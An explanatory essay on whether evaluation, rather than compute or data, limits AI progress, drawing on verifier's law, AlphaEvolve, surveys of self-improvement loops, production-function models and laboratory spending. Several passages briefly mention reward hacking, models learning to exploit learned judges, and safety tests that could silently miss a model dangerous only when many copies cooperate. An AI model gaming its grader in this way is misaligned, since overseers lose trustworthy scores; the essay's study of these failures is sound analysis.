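# Whether evaluation, rather than compute or data, is the binding constraint on AI progress

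## What the claim says, and what makes a constraint binding

Many researchers now think that artificial intelligence (AI) improves only as fast as people and machines can check its output, so evaluation has replaced computing power and data as the scarce input. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and concluded that "one bottleneck recurs everywhere: the evaluator". Recursive self-improvement is a repeating loop in which AI systems do the work that makes the next AI systems better. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) extends the claim to the whole economy and argues that "human verification bandwidth" limits growth. Others think that chips and electricity, or data, set the pace. Still others accept that AI improves more slowly at work that is hard to check, but see nothing that blocks its progress there.

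Suppose a software team uses AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own by running code and using tools, to write 100 patches (proposed code changes) a day. Its reviewers can read 20 a day, and the team accepts only patches they have read. If four in five patches are good, the team gains 16 good patches a day, and 80 unread ones join the backlog. Doubling the agents would still yield 16 and make the backlog grow faster, while doubling the reviewers would yield 32. Review remains the constraint until the team has five times its original number of reviewers, enough to read all 100 patches, after which hiring more gains nothing.

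Now suppose the agents improve until only one patch in 1,000 is faulty. The team merges everything and reads 20 patches a day as a spot check. The 80 unread patches include a faulty one about every twelve days, compared with 16 a day at the old error rate. Output rises to 100 patches a day, and doubling the number of agents doubles it, even though nobody reviews any faster. But the team has to know that the error rate is this low. To be 95% confident of it, the reviewers need to read about 3,000 patches in a row without finding a fault. At 20 a day, that takes 150 working days, and by then the team will probably be using a different model.

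Something close to the first half of this story has happened at Anthropic. According to the company's *When AI builds itself*, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and human review became "a new bottleneck". Anthropic acknowledges that the code count overstates the gain in productivity. It invokes Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design under which the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If writing code takes four fifths of the time and review takes one fifth, even instant writing would make the whole job only five times faster. Some teams respond by accepting fewer submissions for review. *The Final Bottleneck*, a developer's essay, gives the example of Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes patches from anyone its maintainers do not already trust.

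### How developers make a language model

Training a large language model begins with pretraining. Developers have the model predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text, and adjust its weights to make the actual next token more probable. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the formal objective as maximising the sum of log P(xₜ | x₍<t₎), the log-probability of each token given those before it. Nobody has to grade anything at this stage, because the text supplies the correct next token. Many developers then add midtraining on hundreds of billions of tokens of long documents and records of agents at work, as *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes, before fine-tuning the model on example answers.

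Reinforcement learning comes next, and it requires a grader. The model attempts a task many times, the grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the grader is an automatic check, such as whether the final answer matches the key or the code passes its tests. An environment is a training task packaged with its setting and its grader. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained with verifiable rewards because every task in the collection had an unambiguous check. The alternative was a reward model, a second network that learns to predict quality ratings, but its "noise could dominate the gradient signal". The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes using automatic checks where an objective test existed and a reward model elsewhere.

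In a review of 2025 quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called training on verifiable rewards the "de facto new major stage". He added that it gave so much capability per dollar that it took over compute meant for pretraining. This is relevant to both sides of the argument, because laboratories needed a great deal of compute to exploit the new method, and the compute was worth using there because automatic graders existed.

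### Compute, data and evaluators

Compute is the amount of calculation a developer can run for training, experiments or inference (using a finished model). Data is the text, example answers and records that models learn from. An evaluator is anything that assesses the quality of a candidate output. Some evaluators are verifiers, such as proof checkers and test suites, which check outputs against a fixed standard. Others are judges, such as reward models, human raters and language models instructed to grade, which rate quality without a guarantee of being right. Verifiers differ in strength. A sound proof checker never accepts an invalid proof, but, as Chen and colleagues point out, code can pass every test and still be wrong.

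Evaluation capacity is how many outputs an organisation can judge in a given time, at what cost and with what accuracy. Catalini and colleagues observe that someone who can judge one agent's work well may not have time to judge a hundred agents at once. A task is verifiable to the extent that people or machines can check its result quickly, cheaply and accurately. Jason Wei's "verifier's law", discussed in the next section, ties AI progress on a task to this property. When evaluation is inaccurate, training can produce reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the evaluator was meant to reward. A model can also be better at checking answers than at producing them. If it is right 40% of the time when it answers directly, and 60% of the time when it picks among ten of its own answers, its generation-verification gap is 20 percentage points.

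It is not obvious that evaluation should count as a separate input alongside compute and data, since running a test suite uses compute, an answer key is data, and an expert's time is labour. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models AI research with labour, several kinds of compute, and data as separate inputs. It includes verification only as something that takes more resources for some tasks than for others, which is one reason AI may speed up some parts of research more than others. The evaluation claim adds to a model like this only if there is some difficulty in turning more compute, data or labour into more good judgements.

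### Four places where evaluation acts

Developers rely on evaluation at four points. It supplies the training signal in reinforcement learning. Researchers need it to choose which ideas to test. That choice is a large part of research taste, the skill of choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting their results. Someone also has to evaluate finished work, as with the patches, to decide whether to accept it. Finally, developers evaluate each new model to find out whether it is better than the last.

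Evaluation can limit progress at one stage without limiting it at another. Competition mathematics is easy to use for training, since a program can compare the model's answer with the key. But when the trained model is given a new problem with no key, checking its final answer alone is almost as hard as finding it, as *Rethinking Verifiability* explains. Conversely, AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that varies programs and keeps the best scorers, needs a reliable score for the problem it is working on but no stock of solved problems.

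It is less clear whether evaluation limits the choice of ideas. Anthropic reports far more new ideas, tools and simulations than its staff can pursue, which could reflect a shortage of judgement or of people and machines. Research taste also involves more than evaluation. Chen and colleagues distinguish judging a proposed direction, which is a kind of checking, from coming up with a question or noticing that an old one is no longer worth asking. A better evaluator helps with judging directions but may not help with the other two.

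Training can continue even when measurement falls behind. The research group METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. Anthropic had already trained the model by the time METR's measurements approached that limit.

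### Binding at the margin

A binding constraint is the input whose increase would raise output most while the others stay fixed. This differs from calling something a bottleneck because it is expensive or has a queue in front of it. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) worked out a version of this idea for governments choosing among economic reforms. They assign each obstacle a multiplier, λ, which is the direct gain from easing it slightly and is zero where the obstacle does not bind. They note that a country may tax foreign borrowing very heavily and still gain almost nothing from ending the tax if it lacks demand for investment. For the patch team under full review, one more review adds 0.8 of a good patch and one more written patch adds nothing. Under spot checks, these values roughly swap.

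Hausmann and colleagues also warn that easing one constraint can make another worse. Doubling the number of agents might even lower the team's output if reviewers have to spend much of their time sorting the work waiting for review.

Comparing a reviewer with a chip requires a common scale. One is elasticity, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the percentage change in output from a one-percent change in an input, with the other inputs fixed. Under full review, the elasticity is 1 for reviewers and 0 for agents. Another scale, gain per dollar, poses a problem for the claim. A firm that spends well shifts money to whichever input yields the most per dollar until the yields are equal. Cunningham and colleagues show that each input's share of spending then equals its elasticity, provided that doubling all the inputs doubles output. So if AI laboratories are shortest of evaluation, and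 money can buy it, they should be spending heavily on it. Low spending would suggest that evaluation is not the binding constraint, that the laboratories have misjudged where to spend, or that money cannot buy more evaluation in time, as when a competent reviewer takes ten years to train.

Cunningham and colleagues propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Adding a question about twice the evaluation capacity would be an easy and direct test of the claim.

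### Slowing progress and capping it

How much a shortage hurts depends on whether other inputs can stand in for the scarce one. A standard formula for this, with everything except compute and evaluation left out, is

Y = [aC^r + (1 − a)E^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, meaning the pace of progress, C is compute, E is evaluation capacity, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. The parameter r, which is at most 1, sets the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), which measures how readily one input replaces the other. The inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. As r approaches 0, the elasticity approaches 1 and the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = C^a × E^(1 − a). The table holds evaluation at 1, sets a to one half, and raises compute from a starting point where output is also 1.

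| r | Elasticity of substitution | Y at C = 2 | Y at C = 10 | Y at C = 100 | Ceiling on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.46 | 4.33 | 30.25 | none |
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 10.00 | none |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.77 | 5.99 | 32 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| −∞ | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

The bottom row describes the patch team when it reviews every patch and writes patches faster than it can read them. The row for r = −1 is Amdahl's law, with the two stages taking equal time at the start. If a laboratory in that row already has 100 units of compute, doubling compute raises its output only from 1.98 to 1.99, while doubling evaluation raises it to 3.92, so evaluation is a bottleneck. Evaluation is equally scarce for a laboratory in the top row with the same resources, but it is not a bottleneck there, because doubling compute raises output by 89% and doubling evaluation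 raises it by only 8%.

When r is below 0, output is capped at (1 − a)^(1/r) × E, however much compute is added. At r = 0, a hundredfold increase in compute raises output only tenfold, which is a severe slowdown, but output has no cap. When there is a cap, it rises with evaluation capacity. If that capacity grows by 10% a year and compute grows much faster, output ends up growing by about 10% a year.

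The two cases are hard to distinguish using early evidence. With ten times the compute, the capped row at r = −0.2 gives 2.77 and the uncapped row at r = 0 gives 3.16, a difference too small to detect in any real measurement of research progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies the same formula to AI researchers and compute, and warns against borrowing r from other industries. Economists often estimate r where the ratio of inputs varies only about twofold, whereas in forecasts about AI the ratio varies by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because producers reorganise around whatever they have in plenty. For AI research itself, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that estimates of the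 elasticity of substitution fall on both sides of 1, the value that corresponds to r = 0.

Catalini and colleagues write that society's capacity to verify leaves economic value "strictly capped", but their equations alone don support a claim that strong. They combine human oversight and measurable work in a Cobb-Douglas function, which has no ceiling. The limit comes from what they call the verifiable share, the part of agents' work that people can afford to check. If the share stays at 30%, a hundred times as many agents still do a hundred times as much verified work. Verified work is capped only if the share shrinks as fast as the number of agents grows. They do give a reason to fear some shrinkage, since automating junior jobs removes the training of future reviewers, but how fast the share would shrink is an empirical question. They also count any check that becomes measurable, such as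 a unit test, as execution rather than verification, so even if machines took over nine tenths of today's checking, verification would still be defined as the part left to people.

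## The case that evaluation is the binding constraint

The case that evaluation is the binding constraint starts from how quickly AI has mastered work that a machine can grade. In July 2025, Jason Wei generalized this into a rule in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Wei wrote that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify".

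Wei's main reason is that a neural network learns fastest when it can make many updates, each with a clear signal about what worked. A laboratory that runs a thousand five-second checks at once can grade about 17 million attempts a day. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. A thousand two-year trials, run side by side, would produce 500 results a year.

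### What makes a task checkable

Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable for training. The table shows how they apply to the diet and to another of Wei's examples, a geometry puzzle about fitting 11 hexagons with sides of length 1 into the smallest possible outer hexagon.

| Property | Meaning | Hexagon puzzle | Diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees what a good solution is | A smaller outer hexagon is better | People weigh health, weight and pleasure differently |
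| Fast | A check takes seconds | Yes | Takes years |
| Scalable | Many checks can run at once | Yes | Only with many more volunteers |
| Low noise | The check tracks real quality closely | Exact geometry | Volunteers differ, and some cheat |
| Continuous reward | Solutions can be ranked | By side length | By average health outcomes |

Most benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, lack the last property because they mark each answer right or wrong. Wei points out that averaging over many questions gives a graded score.

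People can also make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key or a good set of tests in advance. Sometimes this preparation helps only a little. For example, a list of famous Dutch soccer players makes it easier to check answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player", but the list may omit some correct answers. People who think evaluation is scarce believe the money should go to this preparation, since a laboratory pays for a set of tests once and can then use it to grade millions of attempts.

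But a prepared check covers only what its makers thought of. Wei says any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram works. They can see that the photos load, but they can't tell whether the passwords are safe.

The verifier's law is also weaker than the claim that evaluation is the binding constraint. The law is that AI will solve the checkable tasks that have a solution, and it doesn't cover the rest. Wei predicts a "jagged edge", with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks, but AI could still improve steadily, if more slowly, at other tasks. Showing that evaluation is the binding constraint would also require evidence that extra compute or data achieves little on tasks that lack checks.

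### AlphaEvolve and FunSearch

Wei's main example of what a good check makes possible is AlphaEvolve. Google DeepMind, which built AlphaEvolve, had earlier used its forerunner, FunSearch, on the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of points, no three on a line, in a grid with three positions along each dimension. Mathematicians want to know how large such a set can be. In FunSearch, a language model wrote short functions for deciding which points to add first. An ordinary program then built the set and counted its points, and the best functions went back to the model as examples to improve on. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496.

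AlphaEvolve applies the same method to whole programs. For the hexagon puzzle, a person supplies a starting program that places the 11 small hexagons, and a scoring program that checks for overlaps and measures the outer hexagon. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks some earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt along with their scores.
2. Google's Gemini models propose changes to the code.
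3. The scoring program runs the new version.
4. The new program and its score go into the database, where high scorers are more likely to serve as starting points for later rounds.

The database also keeps some weaker but different programs so that the search does not settle on one idea too early. On this puzzle, AlphaEvolve reduced the side length of the outer hexagon from the previous best of 3.943 to 3.931.

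Google DeepMind reported more useful results too. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. It wrote a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centres. It also sped up a piece of code used to train Gemini by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. Wei notes that in ordinary machine learning this sort of search would count as overfitting, or doing well only on the problem at hand. That is no drawback in science, where a solution to a single open problem may be enough.

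These results show how far AI can get when answers are quick to check. But evaluation is not the binding constraint on the hexagon puzzle, because the scorer is fast and exact. Better proposals, or more of them, would help most. FunSearch needed millions of samples from its language model, while AlphaEvolve, with stronger models, needs thousands. A better proposer can therefore greatly reduce the number of checks a search requires. Chen and colleagues also describe experiments in which a better search procedure made up for a smaller language model. AlphaEvolve supports the thesis only by comparison with problems for which nobody can write a scorer, and Google DeepMind names the need for an automatic scorer as the system's main limitation.

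### Checking the right thing

If AI masters whatever people can measure, what they choose to measure matters a great deal. Shunyu Yao, then a colleague of Wei's at OpenAI, argued in *The Second Half* (2025) that evaluation was becoming "more important than training". For decades, researchers had won recognition for methods rather than tests. The paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, had more than 160,000 citations, while the report on its main benchmark had about 1,300. Yao thinks this made sense while good methods were hard to find, but by 2025 a general recipe of pretraining, scale and reasoning worked on almost any benchmark. Yao wrote that a new method designed for one task might improve results by 5%, while the next general model would improve them by 30% without targeting that task.

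Yao argues that benchmarks differ from real work. They usually have the model work alone from start to finish, whereas a customer-service agent has to keep talking to the customer. They also treat tasks as unrelated, whereas software engineers get better at fixing a codebase as they get to know it. Yao suspected that this was why AI could beat most people at exams but had had little visible effect on GDP. This shortage differs from the one Wei describes, because a laboratory could have millions of fast, accurate checks and still be training its models for the wrong thing.

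The history in Yao's essay also counts against a simple version of the thesis. OpenAI's early plan was to turn games, websites and computers into environments with automatic rewards. It built a standard collection of them called Gym, followed by World of Bits and Universe. Reinforcement learning worked for the video game Dota and for robotic hands, but it came nowhere near mastering the web, and skills learned in one domain did not carry over to another. In Yao's account, the agents lacked the general knowledge that language pretraining later gave them. OpenAI had plenty of automatic graders at the time, but the lack of pretraining, which takes data and compute, held it back. If evaluation is the binding constraint now, it became one only after pretraining supplied that knowledge.

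Lun Wang, a former Google DeepMind researcher, is concerned with measuring finished models. According to Gizmodo, Wang wrote on leaving the company that most benchmarks and safety tests rest on the assumption that the next model will be a stronger version of the current one. If it is "a different kind of thing", Wang wrote, "our entire evaluation infrastructure breaks silently". The failure would be silent because a test that no longer measures the right thing still produces a score. For example, a safety test that examines one copy of a model at a time would return a clean result for a model that is dangerous only when thousands of copies work together.

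Wang concludes that "self-evolving evaluations" have to come before self-evolving models. This is a strong argument about safety but a weaker one that evaluation limits progress, because a developer that does not notice its tests have failed has no reason to slow down.

### The pattern across 1,250 papers

Chen and colleagues offer broader evidence. They sort the papers they examined by what a system improves and by who approves the change. A system may improve its behaviour while in use (393 papers), its weights through training (340), its evaluator (318), or the process of AI research itself (139). The remaining 60 papers cover theory and safety. Approval also falls into three groups: a person reviews every change, an automatic signal drives the improvement while people audit the results, or the system runs with no human review. Nearly all the work falls into the middle group, so most of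 these systems depend on an automatic signal that stands in for human judgement.

The authors rank these signals in a verification hierarchy. Formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, are at the top, because a system can improve against them indefinitely without accepting a false result. Next are execution signals, such as running the code, applying tests or scoring a benchmark, which are reliable but incomplete. Below them are learned judges, which are limited by their own competence and which a model can learn to exploit. The model's own confidence, or the agreement among its own answers, is at the bottom. The lower signals are less reliable but cover more tasks, since few tasks have a proof checker and a model can report its confidence about any of them.

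Chen and colleagues find that the strength of demonstrated self-improvement follows this order. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use signals from the top two levels. Robotics has no easy equivalent of running the code, so its systems must rely on weaker signals. The researchers call this "a qualitative pattern" and "not a measured law". Their caution is justified because they did not score each system's improvement on a common scale, and a single annotator checked the sorting of papers into categories.

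Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*. They present MetaRSI-v1, a system that improves a model's training data, weights and surrounding software, and propose five laws of self-improvement. Law 1 is "Verification, not capability, sets the frontier." To support it, they counted the self-improvement loops that researchers have closed, meaning that a system used evidence from its own runs to change itself and then carried on in its changed form. They found 55 loops, and placed 22 domains on a five-rung ladder according to how a benchmark of real work in each domain checks results.

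| Rung | Means of checking | Domains with at least one loop | Domains with none | Mean capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests or exact answers | Competitive programming, software engineering, terminal work, olympiad mathematics, research mathematics, graduate science questions, general assistance, multi-step questions, web research | | 91.6 |
| 2 | Simulation | Games and simulated environments | Engineering design | 55.0 |
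| 3 | Reproducing a reported result | Machine-learning replication, single-cell genomics | | 58.6 |
| 4 | Laboratory instruments or robots | Robotic manipulation | Wet-lab protocols, materials science | 32.6 |
| 5 | Expert opinion | Law | Economics, medicine, history, philosophy, classical languages | 72.2 |

The lower three rungs account for 53 of the 55 loops. The rank correlation between a domain's rung and its number of loops is −0.75, where −1 would mean that every step up the ladder brought fewer loops. Capability also correlates with the number of loops, at 0.64 across the 17 domains that have a capability score. Tan and colleagues find that among domains of similar capability, the correlation between rung and loops is still −0.67. But among domains on similar rungs, the correlation between capability and loops falls to 0.45, which is not statistically significant.

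The table's top rung is its most striking part. Researchers have closed a loop in single-cell genomics, where models score 52.8. Models score between 67.8 and 80.8 in economics, medicine, law, history and philosophy, but researchers have closed only one loop across all five domains. Tan and colleagues see this as capability that nobody is using because there is no checker.

### Do researchers just pick the easy domains?

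These counts record what researchers have built, which may be a poor guide to what they could build. Tan and colleagues explain Law 1 by saying that people build loops where they are easy to close, and that they are easy to close where verification takes no effort. If so, the table would look much the same even if self-improvement worked as well in law as in coding, as long as legal experiments were slower and harder to publish.

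They argue that self-improvement must move beyond tasks a machine can check, but they test MetaRSI-v1 on coding, mathematics and multiple-choice science, where it raises the average score of a 35-billion-parameter model by 10.9 points. They chose these tasks because the standard of evidence is highest for them. That is sensible, but the same reasoning would steer researchers away from law even if the method worked there.

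Wei's evidence has the same weakness. Wei observes that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks and that most of these are easy to verify. But Wei adds that a benchmark without the first four properties is unlikely to become popular, so there are few hard-to-check benchmarks on which AI could have succeeded or failed. Chen and colleagues suggest that researchers' choice of topics is influenced by the availability of verifiers that take few resources to run. They also list the cost of entry, fashion, and the lack of rewards for work on theory and governance as possible reasons why papers cluster on certain topics, and leave open how much each contributes.

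The word "demonstrated" raises a further problem, because a researcher needs an evaluator to demonstrate an improvement. If a system became much better at both coding and legal argument, the gain in coding would be easy to prove, but the gain in legal argument would be easy to dispute. Weak evaluators would therefore produce weak demonstrations even of real improvements. This problem affects the count of loops, because Tan and colleagues include only systems with a quantitative result on a named benchmark. They recently enlarged the count from 22 loops to 55, and none of the additions came from the top two rungs. They regard this as confirmation, but the new systems had to meet the same benchmark requirement.

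The statistics are also less decisive than Law 1 suggests. With 17 domains, the 95% confidence interval around capability's correlation of 0.45 runs from about −0.06 to 0.77, so capability could matter as much as verification or hardly at all. The capability scores are also not comparable, because those for law, medicine and economics come from exam-style questions, while the score for machine-learning replication comes from practical competition tasks. In six domains, Tan and colleagues found that scores were 35 to 83 points lower on harder, more practical benchmarks than on exam-style or easier ones. A model that answers 68% of legal exam questions correctly may still be a poor lawyer, in which case a lack of capability could explain the lack of loops.

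Better evidence comes from changing the checker while keeping the task the same. Chen and colleagues cite the Mirror Loop study, in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, but a single outside check in the third round raised it again. Because the task stayed the same, the objection that researchers chose an easier domain does not apply. The one loop in law also fits the idea that loops appear where checkers exist. Its system learned to classify cases by charge, a narrow task with answers that a machine can check, whereas most legal work has no such checker.

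Still, a good checker does not guarantee that training will improve a model. Chen and colleagues also describe a coding model trained with rewards from an accurate pass-or-fail test. Its success rate rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes to almost zero.

A loop can also run without an automatic checker. Of the 45 systems that Tan and colleagues examined, 31 worked towards an answer or test that a machine could check, and ten took their rewards from a game or simulator. The other four relied on a judge model, a rubric or expert review, though they do not show that loops without an automatic checker improve as quickly as loops with one. To test this more fairly, researchers could give several teams the same budget to build loops in law and in coding, then have independent experts compare each system's work from before and after without knowing which was which.

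### Which questions deserve an answer

Even a perfect checker would not settle what is worth evaluating. Chen and colleagues concede that this question is "logically prior" to their hierarchy, which ranks ways of checking progress towards a goal but does not cover whether the goal is a good one. They describe a failure they call frame lock-in, in which a system keeps improving, with honest and accurate feedback, at something no longer worth doing. For example, a proof checker can keep confirming theorems in a subject that mathematicians have lost interest in.

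Better checking could make matters worse if it drew researchers towards whatever is easiest to measure. Chen and colleagues propose a benchmark that would give AI systems deliberately outdated goals and score them on whether they notice. They say it could be built with current methods, but it does not yet exist.

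## The case that compute is the binding constraint

Even with a perfect way to evaluate its work, a laboratory would still need compute to produce something to evaluate. People who think compute is the binding constraint may mean any of three kinds. Training compute is used to produce the finished model, experimental compute to test ideas in trial runs beforehand, and inference compute to run finished models, including those that now do research.

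One way to separate these arguments from the evaluation claim is to imagine that anyone could get a free, instant and accurate score for any finished piece of work, whether a proof, a patch or a trained model.

### Training the model

The oldest argument is about training compute. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* points out that many of AI's founding ideas date from the 1950s and 1960s, when researchers lacked the resources to use them. It concludes that algorithms were "probably not the binding constraint". According to Our World in Data, the computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. The highest estimate, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is about 9.4 × 10^26 operations.

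Better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, but some algorithms may help only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this limit with a deliberately extreme formula, C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the efficiency of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 1 to 10 lifts capability from 10 to 100, but raising A further achieves nothing until the developer gets more compute. Cunningham and colleagues also cite estimates that pretraining algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. The gap may exist because researchers expected more compute and looked for algorithms that would exploit it. If compute stopped growing, researchers might get better at finding algorithms for small runs.

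If evaluation took no effort, pretraining would not benefit, because the text already supplies the right answer. Reinforcement learning would benefit greatly, because a laboratory could train a model on legal advice as easily as on mathematics. But every attempt by the model and every update to it would still require compute, and laboratories would want even more chips because they would have many more tasks worth training on.

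This shows that compute would be the binding constraint if evaluation required no resources, but not that it is the binding constraint now. More agents would help the patch team from the first section only once it had enough reviewers.

### Running experiments

Final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly shape a released model. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that, apart from ideas getting harder to find, the pace of algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute alone. The paper makes this assumption partly because it is plausible and partly to keep the model simple.

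Compute would not be the binding constraint if more researchers, human or artificial, could make up for a shortage of chips by designing better experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* tests this with 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Whitfill and Wu look at how each company changed its mix of chips and staff as their relative prices changed. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company with an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 will use six times as much compute per researcher, while one with an elasticity of zero won't change its mix.

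They make the estimate in two ways, with opposite results.

| | Raw compute | Frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers work with | The total amount of research compute | The number of experiments near the size of the largest models |
| Its price relative to wages | Fell sharply | Rose |
| Estimated elasticity (standard error) | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| Meaning | Researchers and compute are substitutes | Researchers and experiments are complements |

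The elasticity cannot be negative in their model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The two results differ because they use different prices to explain the same shift in spending. Over the decade, the companies devoted a growing share of their research budgets to compute. If the amount of compute is what matters, its price was falling, and the companies were switching to the cheaper input, as buyers do when one input can replace another. But the largest models grew so fast that experiments close to their size became more expensive. If experiments of that size are what matter, the companies were spending a larger share on something whose price was rising, as buyers do when they can't replace it.

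We cannot tell from the data which interpretation is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the same company and year implies a ratio of nine to one. An error in this ratio matters only if the true ratio changed over time, and Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason. A later review, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), calls the evidence mixed because nobody has established whether experiments must grow along with the largest models.

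If scores for trained models were free, laboratories would save the cost of running benchmarks and some of the time researchers spend interpreting results. But they would still have to train each experimental model before scoring it, so experiments would use nearly as many chips.

### Running AI researchers

Laboratories also need chips to run the AI agents that do research. *Data Insights*, a series on AI trends from the research group Epoch AI, shows that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has been doubling roughly every month. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows only about 2.5-fold a year. A laboratory that started with 1% of its chips running agents and doubled that share every month would be using all its chips within seven months if it added no more. More efficient software and hardware would delay this, since the world's capacity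 to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Free evaluation would increase the demand for compute most in this case. The patch team could merge every good patch immediately, so each additional agent would be worth running. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of complementary tasks, some of which only humans can do. If checking is one of those human tasks, free evaluation would leave fewer of them to limit the agents.

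However, more agents do not always help, even when checking is easy. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Since speed is easy to measure and extra spending on the agents achieved little, a lack of good ideas probably limited their progress.

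### The economics of recursive self-improvement

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the September 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, combines the three uses of compute in one model with three kinds of feedback. First, past algorithmic progress affects how hard the next improvement is to find. Second, better algorithms produce more capable models, which help find better algorithms; the paper calls this the core feedback loop. Third, revenue from capable models pays for more compute and data, though this feedback is slower.

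Leaving out the money, progress accelerates without any added compute or staff if

s + p × q > 1

Here s is the percentage change in the speed of algorithmic progress when existing algorithms are 1% better and model capability stays the same. The core loop is p × q, where q is the percentage gain in capability from 1% better algorithms, and p is the percentage gain in the speed of progress from 1% more capability. The growth rate rises only if the speed of improvement grows faster than the algorithms do, so the threshold for s + p × q is 1. If s is 0.4, p is 0.5 and q is 0.8, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, and growth slows.

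To apply this to real laboratories, the economists measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive over a period in which Anthropic's models gained about 16 points. That is a gain of 9% per point. The economists think the fourfold figure is too high, but they also think the gain per point has been rising.

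The paper lists five possible bottlenecks: labour, experimental compute, inference compute, training compute and data. It doesn't list evaluation, which it treats only as a difficulty that varies from task to task. For example, the economists expect AI to help more with making inference efficient than with designing new model architectures, which are harder to test.

But evaluation may still be important even though it is not on the list. If engineers spend half their time reviewing code written by AI, that already lowers their reported productivity, and therefore the 9%. The model cannot separate that loss from one caused by a lack of chips.

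A related model, from Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), does include evaluation. It multiplies the potential gain from AI research by the fraction that survives the development process, then divides by the rate at which progress gets harder. If this ratio is above 1, improvements build on one another. Failed evaluations, slow human review and a shortage of experimental capacity all reduce the surviving fraction. Suppose the potential gain is 1.5 times the rate at which progress gets harder. If 60% of the gain survives, the ratio is 0.9 and each improvement leads to a smaller one. If better checking raises the fraction to 80%, the ratio is 1.2. In the basic model, adding chips makes progress faster but doesn't move the ratio across the threshold of 1. Burtsev does not estimate how much of the potential gain is lost to poor evaluation.

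### What laboratories spend

Laboratories behave as if compute matters. Josh You (2026) found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending is growing more slowly, but still about threefold a year. Epoch AI reports that the total computing power of the Google AI chips Broadcom shipped doubled from the second quarter of 2026 to the third. Researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models, according to one estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

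Figures for spending on grading are much harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates even of what laboratories spend on data, which would include many of the tasks and answer keys they buy. Grading costs are also split between compute, data and pay in the accounts.

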